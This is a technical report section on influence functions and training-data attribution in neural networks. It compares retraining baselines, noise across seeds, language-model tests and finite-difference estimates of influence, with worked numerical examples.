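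A second experiment by Bae and colleagues is more independent, because it uses the ordinary training loss. They trained the network further on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without z. They subtracted the first set of parameters from the second and added the difference to θₛ, which removes most of the effect of the extra training. The table gives Pearson correlations with influence estimates for four perceptrons.

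| Data | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two retrainings | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting a control run therefore recovers much of the agreement without changing the loss. This supports the claim that unfinished training causes much of the disagreement in warm-start comparisons. The subtraction does not reduce the warm-start gap, since both runs start from the trained network.

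Whether that gap matters depends on the use. Bae and colleagues say that the uses that motivate influence functions typically do not need exact leave-one-out retraining. They test one such use, finding mislabelled images, for which it is enough that an image stands out in the trained model. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a tenth of MNIST and ranked all the images by their influence on the training loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions gave similar results.

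Other uses do need the model that would have resulted from training from scratch without the data. These include paying data owners for what their data added and predicting the effect of filtering a dataset before training. Sindlinger and colleagues list compensation among the applications of attribution and warn that wrong estimates could make it unfair. The PBRF is unsuitable for these uses because it starts from a network that has already learned from the data.

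### Influence fades as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues object that the analysis of the PBRF relies on convexity, which their own theory does not need. They attribute the main difficulty to the length of retraining.

Consider two training runs with the same starting point and data order, where one gives z an extra weight ε. Let δ be the difference between their parameters. To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η changes it as follows:

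δ ← (I − ηH)δ − ηεg

Here H and g are the Hessian and the example's gradient at the current step. The first term carries forward the difference accumulated so far, and the second is the direct effect of the extra weight. In directions with negative curvature, the accumulated difference grows at every step, as a small displacement from a saddle point does.

Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the two runs:

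‖δ‖ ≤ CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, C bounds the effect of the reweighting on the gradient, and A bounds how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. For a short run, the distance is roughly proportional to ε. Over a long run, the exponential can make the distance too large for a first-order estimate to describe.

In experiments, the distance between runs did grow exponentially with S, which an upper bound alone cannot prove. The experiments gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, a language model, on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The growth had two phases with different rates. In the second phase for BERT, the exponent per unit of S was between 30 and 130. An exponent of 100 would multiply the distance by 2.7 every 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

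In a second experiment, they picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they subtracted a hundredth of its loss at every step of further training and recorded how the 16 test losses differed from those in an unmodified run. They correlated these differences with the influence scores from the starting checkpoint. They kept the data order and all random numbers fixed, and repeated the experiment with different examples 25 times for BERT and nine times for the ResNet.

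For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, the gradient product's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The language model T5 and a vision transformer showed the same decline. Conjugate gradient gave correlations around zero throughout, so Schioppa and colleagues switched to a related solver that does not need a positive-definite Hessian.

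The weight change in this experiment, a hundredth, was 500 times the 1/50,000 change from removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Smaller changes might stay predictable for longer, since the two runs would first differ by less. But the experiment rules out randomness as the only cause of failure. Fixing every random number makes a training run repeatable, yet the final parameters can still depend on ε in a way that no straight line fits.

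Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and propose using them for this. To correct a wrong prediction, they find the 50 training examples that most support it, relabel them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tune for up to 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than doing the same with random examples. On CIFAR-10, the gain in success rate averaged only 2%.

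They also tried 14 pairs from a dataset of online comments. Each pair consisted of a misclassified test comment and an influential training comment with a wrong label. Correcting the training label fixed the prediction after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs.

### Noise in the effect of a single example

Most training runs are not deterministic, so the effect of removing one example is random. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this effect can be distinguished from the noise. They used 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, training sets small enough to retrain without each image in turn. For each removal, they compared 50 models trained with the image to 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of the last five checkpoints from each of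 ten training runs.

They then tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network. A low p-value, usually one below 0.05, means that the effect is consistent across runs.

| Data | What varied between runs | Retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 |
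| MNIST, three digits | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

Varying the initialisation adds more noise than varying the data order. Fixing the initialisation made most effects consistent on the digits, but not on CIFAR-10. Larger models were also noisier. When only the data order varied on the digits, the average p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with a third layer and to 0.786 with a vision transformer.

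These p-values are best read as a ranking. If every effect were zero, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test is miscalibrated. The training sets were also tiny, and in a larger dataset each image matters less, so its effect is harder to detect.

Noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because it remained after averaging. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the initialisation on the digits, they found no correlation between the average influence score and the average effect of retraining. The scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example. This fits the results of both Bae and Schioppa. An influence score describes a small local change to a trained network, while leave-one-out retraining changes the whole path of training.

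Some pairs of training and test images did have consistent effects. These pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods only on them.

### Tests on language models

Removing one sentence from a language model's training data usually has too small an effect to measure, so recent tests change or remove many examples at once. In early tests reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

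Three papers from autumn 2026 tested influence scores by retraining. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to control abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstention queries, and selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

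Deleting and doubling examples are finite versions of the change the derivative describes. Both had unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and the effects did not become more regular when Luo and colleagues varied the weight. Rewriting the responses had much larger and more lasting effects in the intended direction, and these were stronger for influential examples than for random ones.

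They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the scores on one benchmark of harmful prompts, where higher is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.792. According to the influence scores, giving extra weight to "helpful" examples should strengthen refusal, and giving extra weight to "harmful" ones should weaken it.

| Intervention | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
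|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the helpful examples should have lowered the score and deleting the harmful ones should have raised it, but both gave 0.784. Rewriting examples had large effects, but rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones, so on this benchmark selecting which examples to rewrite did little to lower the score further. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse also cut the score on a test of harmless prompts from 0.516 to 0.252, because the model refused too often.

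Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting a response changes the example's gradient, so it does not test the derivative's prediction. The success of rewriting shows that influence scores can find examples relevant to a behaviour. The deletion results show that the same scores did not predict the effect of removing those examples.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, got a much better result from deletion. They trained five small transformers (67 million parameters each) on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, they ranked the sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. They set aside every sentence that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch with the same initialisation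 and data order.

For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

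This is evidence that influence scores can carry information about a cold start, at least for large groups. Dai and colleagues caution that the test does not show the scores predict the size of an effect. The drops were also generally largest for phenomena that the models had learned poorly. The original accuracy on one of these was 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the drops may reflect quirks of the test sentences.

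Both teams removed about 2.5% of the training data, so the share removed does not explain their different results. Luo and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data, and a pre-trained model may already have most of what it needs to abstain or refuse. Dai and colleagues removed sentences from all of the model's training data. They also measured success by the model's preference between two sentences, which is nearly the same quantity they had used to compute influence, whereas Luo and colleagues measured abstention, which is a property of a whole generated answer.

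Sindlinger and colleagues started by establishing which data caused a behaviour. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once with the full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these items, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

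With the largest grammar model, the share depended strongly on the construction. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for both a type of question and words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. For facts, the share was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and the gradient product without curvature was consistently the weakest.

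A low share does not necessarily mean the method failed. Dai and colleagues showed that sentences without a construction can matter a great deal for learning it, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the influential sentences outside the filtered set were still linguistically related to the test item. For facts, even the known cause was hard to isolate, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus by less than four percentage points. This left 52 usable facts in one corpus and 261 in the other. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with a single random seed, so the full and filtered models may have differed on some items by chance.

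## Estimating influence by training with a changed weight

In most of the experiments so far, researchers calculated influence from a formula and checked the result by retraining. Retraining can also produce the estimate itself, as a finite difference.

### Forward, backward and central differences

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a training example z and a positive step size h.
2. Train the model with h added to the weight of z, with h subtracted from it, or once each way.
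3. Measure the test loss T of each trained model.
4. Subtract one loss from the other and divide by the difference in weight.

The table lists three versions, and its last column applies each to the parameter θ in the five-number example, for the number 10 and h = 1/5. The derivative in this case is 6.

| Version | Formula | Training runs for m examples | Estimate for the number 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
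| Forward | [T(h) − T(0)] / h | m + 1 | 5 |
| Backward | [T(0) − T(−h)] / h | m + 1 | 7.5 |
| Central | [T(h) − T(−h)] / 2h | 2m | 6.25 |

With h = 1/n, the backward difference is the leave-one-out effect multiplied by n. A smaller h keeps z in the training set at a reduced weight. Subtracting more than 1/n makes the weight negative, so a higher loss on z lowers the training objective.

The forward and backward versions each use the same unchanged-weight run for all m examples, so they need about half as many runs as the central version. With R seeds per run, the forward or backward version takes R(m + 1) runs and the central version takes 2Rm. Ranking all 60,000 MNIST training images with ten seeds would take 600,010 runs with the forward version. *RelatIF* (2020) calls such exhaustive retraining computationally prohibitive.

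The amount of computation does not depend much on the number of test examples, because each trained model can be evaluated on any number of them. The influence formula, by contrast, requires one inverse-Hessian-vector product per test example. Direct estimation is therefore better suited to measuring the influence of a few training examples on many test examples. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, describe such a problem, in which a company that pays a publisher for its data might need attributions for billions of user queries.

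### Why no Hessian is needed

The influence formula uses the inverse Hessian to predict where training would end if the weight changed. The direct estimator instead trains with the changed weight, which requires only ordinary gradients.

For small steps the two agree, as Ma and Nyarko show for gradient descent. Start at a minimum θ(0) and add h to the weight of z. To first order, the difference δ between the new and old parameters follows the recursion from the previous section, with ε = h and a fixed Hessian. Starting from δ = 0, the result after t steps with learning rate η is

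δ = −hη [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^(t−1)] g = −h H⁻¹ [I − (I − ηH)^t] g

If every curvature is positive and η is small enough, (I − ηH)^t shrinks to zero as t grows, and δ/h approaches the influence function, −H⁻¹g. LiSSA sums the same series, but training with a changed weight doesn't require calculating Hessian-vector products, because the change in the gradient as the parameters move already reflects the curvature.

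Ma and Nyarko use the central difference. For each training example, they run gradient descent twice from the trained parameters, once with the example's weight raised and once with it lowered. They add damping to keep the descent stable along directions of negative curvature. They store both sets of parameters, so each later query takes two forward passes. Storage could become a problem, because covering all of MNIST for a network with 110,000 parameters would mean keeping about 13 billion numbers.

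They tested the method on a network of that size. Its linear datamodelling score was about 0.49, at least as high as the other methods' scores. Its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only 0.022, and the other methods did no better, so the leave-one-out test is little help in judging which method is more accurate.

### The "finite influence function" is a formula

Lyu and colleagues define a "finite influence function", which sounds like the same thing but involves no retraining. Let H_z be the Hessian of the loss on z at the original parameters. In this report's notation, their definition is

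F(h) = −(H + hH_z)⁻¹ g

F(h) is derived by expanding the zero-gradient equation for the reweighted objective around θ(0) and dropping the higher-order terms, which leaves hg + (H + hH_z)δ = 0. Solving for δ and dividing by h gives F(h). The ordinary influence function has H in place of H + hH_z, so it equals F(0).

The finite version accounts for how the new weight changes the Hessian, but it still assumes that the curvature stays the same as the parameters move. This assumption holds in the five-number example, so the formula is exact there. In the earlier example with training loss 0.01θ²/2 + θ⁴/4, the loss on z is linear, so H_z is zero and the formula gives −100 for every h, but retraining with h = 0.01 gives −20.

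Lyu and colleagues chose this definition for editing models, where the aim is to approximate the full effect of removing data without retraining. It still needs an inverse-Hessian-vector product, so it has the same problems with flat directions and negative curvature.

### Where training starts and how long it lasts

A direct estimate depends on the training procedure as well as on h. The choice between a cold start, a warm start and a proximal objective changes what the estimate measures, as it does for leave-one-out retraining.

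After only a few steps of a warm-started run, the series above is close to ηt times the identity matrix, so the estimate is nearly proportional to the example's gradient and the curvature has almost no effect. The series approaches the inverse Hessian only as the run gets longer.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues measured how much this changes the ranking of training examples. They used Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of examples. In their logistic regression on clothing images, the rankings after one and five gradient steps had a correlation of 0.957, but the one-step ranking had a correlation of 0.043 with the ranking from the damped inverse-Hessian formula. The model's loss is convex and has a single minimum, so the disagreement comes from the length of training rather than jumps between minima.

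Longer runs do not always give better results. On MNIST, Ma and Nyarko's scores rose quickly over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. With the largest learning rate, the scores eventually fell, perhaps because the parameters had moved too far for a linear approximation.

The runs being compared must also stop at the same point. Dai and colleagues evaluated each retrained language model at the epoch they had selected for its reference model, even if another epoch would have been better for the retrained one. *LoRIF* points out that deleting many examples also reduces the number of training steps when the number of epochs is fixed. Changing the examples' weights instead keeps the number of steps the same.

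### Controlling for the extra training

Unfinished training can swamp a warm-started estimate. In the earlier example where training on θ²/2 stopped at θ = 0.1, the correct derivative is −1. Suppose we raise the weight of z by h = 0.001 and train to the minimum, which is now at −0.001. Comparing this with the stored model gives

(−0.001 − 0.1) / 0.001 = −101

Nearly all of this comes from training that hadn't finished. To remove it, we can subtract the result of a control run with unchanged weights, like the one Bae and colleagues used. The control ends at 0, so the quotient becomes (−0.001 − 0) / 0.001 = −1.

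The central difference needs no separate control, since both runs include the extra training. In this example, the runs end at −0.001 and +0.001, which again gives an estimate of −1.

Ma and Nyarko also propose a variant that halves the computation but lacks this protection. They run only the version with the raised weight, then reflect the resulting parameter through the starting point to approximate the result of the other run. In this example, the parameter moves by −0.101, so the reflected point is 0.201 and the quotient is again −101. They assume in their analysis that the original gradient is close to zero, in which case the variant adds only a small error.

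Missing controls may explain why two measures of influence disagreed in an experiment by Li and colleagues. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they compared the effect of removing an image with the effect of raising its weight, each time retraining from nearby parameters. After they adjusted the signs so that the two measures should match, the signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of the images, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated. In the logistic regression, the signs agreed for 75% to 78%. Li and colleagues define influence relative to the original model, not a control run. If the original model was not fully trained, further training would move the test loss in the same direction in both experiments, which would make the adjusted signs disagree.

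### Sharing seeds and averaging over them

Sharing the seed between two runs makes part of the training noise cancel. If the noise in each run has standard deviation σ and the noise in the two runs has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

σ √(2(1 − ρ))

The standard deviation of the difference between two paired runs is 1.41σ when the runs are independent (ρ = 0) and 0.2σ when ρ = 0.98. Reaching the same precision with ρ = 0.98 therefore needs one fiftieth as many pairs as with independent runs.

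Even with a shared seed, comparing two runs doesn't isolate the effect of removing an example if the removal shifts all the later examples into different batches. In the *LoRIF* experiment with 2,550 runs, the full and leave-one-out runs for each seed had the same initial parameters, data order and division into batches. Removing an example left one batch with seven examples instead of eight and didn't change the later batches. The experimenters also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic algorithms. Averaged over 50 seeds, the measured effects had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.40 with *LoRIF*'s estimates. The removed examples were chosen at random, but there were only 1,024 training sequences, so each one mattered more than it would in a large dataset.

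Sharing the data order also means that a single pair of runs measures only the effect of z at one particular place in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) shows that the influence function instead approximates an average over the batches in which z could appear. The derivation assumes that the parameters and the Hessian are the same at every checkpoint, which is rarely true. One can estimate the average effect by repeating the paired runs with several seeds, using the same seed for both runs in a pair.

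Independent seeds can also work, but they require more training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used them to detect the effects of removing single examples from the concrete-strength data, but the effects were tiny and detecting them took a very large number of runs. Wang and colleagues also warn that a stable average may require an extremely large number of runs.

Sharing seeds matters less when the change to the data is large. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model, after adding a collection of documents to its training data. The average effect on the added documents, relative to matched documents left out of training, was 0.0221 per token, both with an exact control run and with a control that had a different data order. Detecting the effect would take 13 pairs of documents with the exact control and 14 with the reordered one.

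Averaging also affects how well an attribution method appears to perform. Let ν be the variance of the retraining noise divided by the variance of the true effects. According to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, averaging over R seeds multiplies the Pearson correlation that noise-free retraining would give by

1 / √(1 + ν/R)

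In models trained on random subsets of the data, the measured ν was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. For the ResNet-9, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 with one seed, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. ν should be much larger for single examples, because their effects are smaller.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct the correlation for it. The correction reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs.

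### Further training from a finished model

Many people who want to attribute a model's behaviour to training examples have only the finished model, for example because they downloaded it, so they cannot rerun the original training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution in this case should measure how sensitive the model is to an example rather than how much the example contributed to it. They propose "further training" as the standard for measuring this sensitivity.

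The score is the difference in test loss between a warm-started run without z and a control run, averaged over random seeds:

a(z) = average of [T(further training without z) − T(further training on everything)]

Dividing the score by −1/n would turn it into a backward difference with h = 1/n.

To leave out z, Wei and colleagues follow Schioppa and colleagues in subtracting L(z, θ)/n from the loss of every batch. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with batches of 100, z normally appears once per epoch with a weight of 1/100. Subtracting L(z, θ)/1,000 from the loss of each of the ten batches cancels that weight over the epoch. Because the change is spread evenly over the epoch, it matters less which batch contains z. For other step sizes, h L(z, θ) is added or subtracted instead.

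Any error in the control run shifts the scores of all the training examples by the same amount, and on two datasets this shift varied from epoch to epoch. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all the leave-one-out runs instead of the control run. This keeps the ranking of the examples, but a score then shows only whether an example's effect is above or below average, not whether the example helps or hurts.

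Their experiments covered three kinds of data:

| Data | Model | Training examples left out | Length of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tables, including concrete strength and energy use | Network with two hidden layers | 100 per table | 25 to 500 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2, sentences labelled by sentiment | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

They averaged over 100 seeds and used a tenth of the original learning rate. They then used cosine similarity to compare the scores with those of several attribution methods. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale but, unlike Pearson correlation, is affected by a constant shift.

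The gradient product was among the closest methods at first, but its similarity fell with further training. DataInf, which is meant to approximate an influence function, behaved almost exactly like the gradient product. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA held steady or improved with more training, but they never came as close as the gradient product did at its best. Wei and colleagues summarize the influence methods as "more persistent but never as good" in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

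The series for δ predicts the gradient product's early success, since curvature hardly matters in the first few steps. Influence functions may have done worse partly because of the choice of damping. By Wang and colleagues' rule, t steps with learning rate η correspond to damping of 1/(ηt), so shorter runs need more damping. Wei and colleagues used damping of 0.01 throughout, which corresponds to about 3,300 steps at the learning rate of 0.03 they used on the concrete and energy data. They found that similarity increased with damping, and they suggest adjusting the damping to move between the two kinds of method.

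The steadiness of influence functions also has exceptions. When Wei and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for further training, the similarity of conjugate gradient and LiSSA rose and then fell on the concrete and energy data.

All the methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tabular data. On SST-2, nearly all the further-training scores were close to zero, with one or two large values at either end. Averaging over more seeds increased the similarity in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. The attribution scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch, which was tested on the concrete and energy data.

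Further training still takes a lot of compute. Each run of BERT took about 12 minutes, so the 5,000 runs for 50 examples and 100 seeds took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

Wei and colleagues also derived a correction to the influence formula for models whose training is unfinished. It replaces the example's gradient at the final model with its gradient after further training on the full dataset. They left this correction out of their comparisons to match how existing methods work.

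### A matched pair of pre-training runs

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured how a single example affects pre-training. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage: fluent text about a real person, fluent text about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth condition left the batch unchanged. The four models for each seed were bitwise identical up to step 199.

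This replacement is comparable to a step of h = 1/2,400,000, because the row was one of about 2.4 million that each model saw once. It is not exactly a change of weight, because it happens at one moment in training.

Speck and Shepard tested how well the models predicted the two fluent passages. They compared models trained on one passage with models trained on the other, because two injected models differ only in the passage, whereas an injected model differs from its twin in the whole 1,024-token row. The table gives the advantage in loss, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The last column gives the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting at the end of training.

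| Passage | 50 steps later | End of training | Smallest detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 0.039 | 0.0095 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Real person | 0.044 | −0.0093 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the advantage was present for all eight seeds and both passages. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no effect of either passage. The advantage probably faded for the invented person, since one of the original size would probably have shown up. The experiment was too noisy to tell whether it also faded for the real person. Speck and Shepard added these passage tests after planning the study and injected text at only one point, very early in training. A later example might have a more lasting effect.

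The choice of control mattered here too. At the end of training, one group of injected models differed from their twins by a statistically significant 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift shared by all the injected models. A simple comparison with the twin could have made the difference look like an effect of the passage.

The parameters kept moving apart even as the advantage shrank. The distance between an injected model and its twin was 1.4 after 50 steps and 235 at the end of training, which is 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The distance was nearly the same for all three kinds of text. The final parameter difference therefore mostly reflects how training amplifies a small disturbance, rather than what the model learned from the example.

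## How the step size changes the estimate

A finite difference divides a change in test loss by the step size h. If h is small, the division magnifies the training noise in the measured losses. The quotient also becomes a less accurate estimate of the derivative when h is large, because the response function curves over the step. The best step balances these two errors. For one example in a large dataset, the best step can be thousands of times larger than the weight change that removes the example.

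### Balancing truncation error and noise

Suppose each training run gives the true test loss plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write T′, T″ and T‴ for the first three derivatives of the test loss T(ε) at ε = 0. For small h,

T(h) = T(0) + hT′ + h²T″/2 + …

Subtracting T(0) and dividing by h shows that the forward difference is, on average, about T′ + hT″/2. Its truncation error is therefore about h|T″|/2. The difference between two independent losses has noise of √2σ, and dividing by h turns this into √2σ/h. The mean squared error is the sum of the two squares:

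h²T″²/4 + 2σ²/h²

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best step:

h = √(2√2σ / |T″|)

At this step size, the truncation error and the noise are equal. The same formula appears in *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021), which is about optimisers that estimate gradients from noisy function values.

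In the central difference, the T″ terms cancel. The truncation error is then about h²|T‴|/6 and the noise is σ/(√2h). Minimising the mean squared error in the same way gives

h = (3σ / |T‴|)^(1/3)

The truncation terms approximate the errors in the five-number example, which has no noise. For the number 10, the second derivative of θ is −12 and the third is 36. With h = 1/5, the terms give errors of 1.2 for the forward difference and 0.24 for the central difference. The actual errors were 1 and 0.25.

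### An example with 50,000 training examples

With σ = 0.01, T″ = 10 and n = 50,000, the best forward step is √(0.0283/10), or about 0.053, and the truncation error and noise are then about 0.27 each. The table compares this step with others. The last column is for pairs of runs that share a seed and whose noise has a correlation of ρ = 0.98.

| Step h | Truncation error | Noise, independent seeds | Noise, shared seeds |
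|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 (1/n) | 0.0001 | 707 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| 0.053 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

At h = 1/n, the step that removes one example, the truncation error is negligible but the noise is about 707. Reducing the noise to 0.27 would require averaging about seven million pairs of runs.

The combined error at the best step is about 0.38, so a single pair of runs is enough to detect an influence of 5 but not one of 0.1. An influence of 5 means that removing the example changes the test loss by only 0.0001, which is about 1/140 of the noise in the difference between two runs.

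The best step changes the training data drastically, since adding 0.053 to the weight of one example is like adding about 2,660 copies of it to a dataset of 50,000. A backward step of this size would make the weight strongly negative. Cross-entropy loss on one example has no upper limit, so a flexible network could then keep lowering the objective by getting that example more and more wrong. The central difference has the same problem because one of its two runs lowers the weight.

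Formulas with more points on one side avoid negative weights. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) gives error bounds and best steps for forward formulas with two to five points. One with three points is

[−3T(0) + 4T(h) − T(2h)] / 2h

The three-point formula cancels T″, as the central difference does, but its larger coefficients raise the noise to 2.55σ/h. If T‴ is 100 in the example above, the best three-point step is about 0.08 and the combined error is again about 0.38, so the extra training run does not reduce the error. A central difference would have an error of about 0.13 if training with a negative weight worked.

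In practice, T″ is unknown. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods* estimates it with a second-order difference, such as [T(2t) − 2T(t) + T(0)]/t². The noise in this quotient is √6σ/t². In the example, this is 9.8 for t = 0.05, which is as large as T″ itself, and 2.4 for t = 0.1. But h does not need to be exact. If the estimate of T″ is four times too small, the step is twice too large, and the combined error rises by only 46%.

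### What shared seeds and averaging change

If s is the noise in the difference between two losses, the best forward step is √(2s/|T″|). For runs with a shared seed, s is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.98, s falls from 0.014 to 0.002 and the best step falls from 0.053 to 0.02. The truncation error and the noise in the estimate then fall to 0.1 each. At the much smaller step that removes one example, the noise in the estimate is still 100.

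Averaging over R pairs divides s by √R, but the best step also shrinks, so the combined error falls only as R^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. With a central difference, the error falls as R^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many.

These calculations treat ρ as fixed, but two runs with the same seed should become more alike as h shrinks. How quickly they do so determines the cost of a small step:

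- If each seed has its own smooth response function, the noise in the difference is proportional to h. Dividing by h leaves a constant, the spread of the slopes across seeds. Small steps are then harmless until rounding error matters.
- If each pair of runs has a chance proportional to h of ending in different minima, the noise in the quotient grows as 1/√h.
- If training amplifies any disturbance until the two runs are effectively unrelated, the noise in the quotient grows as 1/h, as it does with independent seeds.

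Long training runs may be close to the last case, since replacing a single row of text greatly changed the final parameters in Speck and Shepard's experiment. The paired models' test losses may still have stayed closer together.

### A large step measures an average slope

The forward difference is exactly the average slope of the test loss between 0 and h:

[T(h) − T(0)] / h = (1/h) ∫₀ʰ T′(ε) dε

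Whether the difference between this average and T′(0) counts as an error depends on what is being estimated. For predicting the effect of removing an example, the average slope from −1/n to 0 is exact and the derivative is an approximation. A step of +0.053 measures the average effect of adding thousands of copies of the example, so it doesn't directly measure either the derivative or the effect of removal.

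The sign of this average can differ from the sign of the derivative, and two examples can swap ranks. Both happen in the five-number model when the test value is 3. Raising the weight of the number 1 moves the mean down from 4, so the test loss falls until the mean reaches 3 and then rises. Raising the weight of the number 2 also moves the mean down, but never below 2.

| Step h | Quotient for the number 1 | Quotient for the number 2 |
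|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (removal) | −5.16 | −3.13 |
| 0 (derivative) | −3 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 4 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

The number 1 is the more helpful of the two for small steps. The order reverses at h = 2/3, and the number 1 appears harmful beyond h = 2. The model is convex and the calculation has no noise, so these changes come entirely from the bend in the curve.

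If T is nearly quadratic over the step, the forward difference is T′ + hT″/2, which changes sign at h = −2T′/T″ when T′ and T″ have opposite signs. Two examples a and b change places at

h = 2(T′ₐ − T′ᵦ) / (T″ᵦ − T″ₐ)

if this is positive. Examples with a weak influence are therefore the most likely to get the wrong sign. In the dataset of 50,000, an example with T′ = −0.2 and T″ = 10 changes sign at h = 0.04. At the "best" step of 0.053, its quotient averages about +0.07. That step minimises the error in the size of the influence, which does not guarantee the right sign.

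### When the response jumps

The formulas for the best step assume that T is smooth between 0 and h. Suppose instead that the test loss jumps by 0.5 at ε = 0.001 because training ends in a different minimum, as in the earlier double-well example. Steps below 0.001 are unaffected. With a step just above 0.001, the jump adds about 500 to the quotient. With a step of 0.053, it adds 9.4, which is about 25 times the combined error given by the formulas. A larger step reduces the effect of the jump further but increases the ordinary truncation error. If the jump is at zero, the derivative does not exist.

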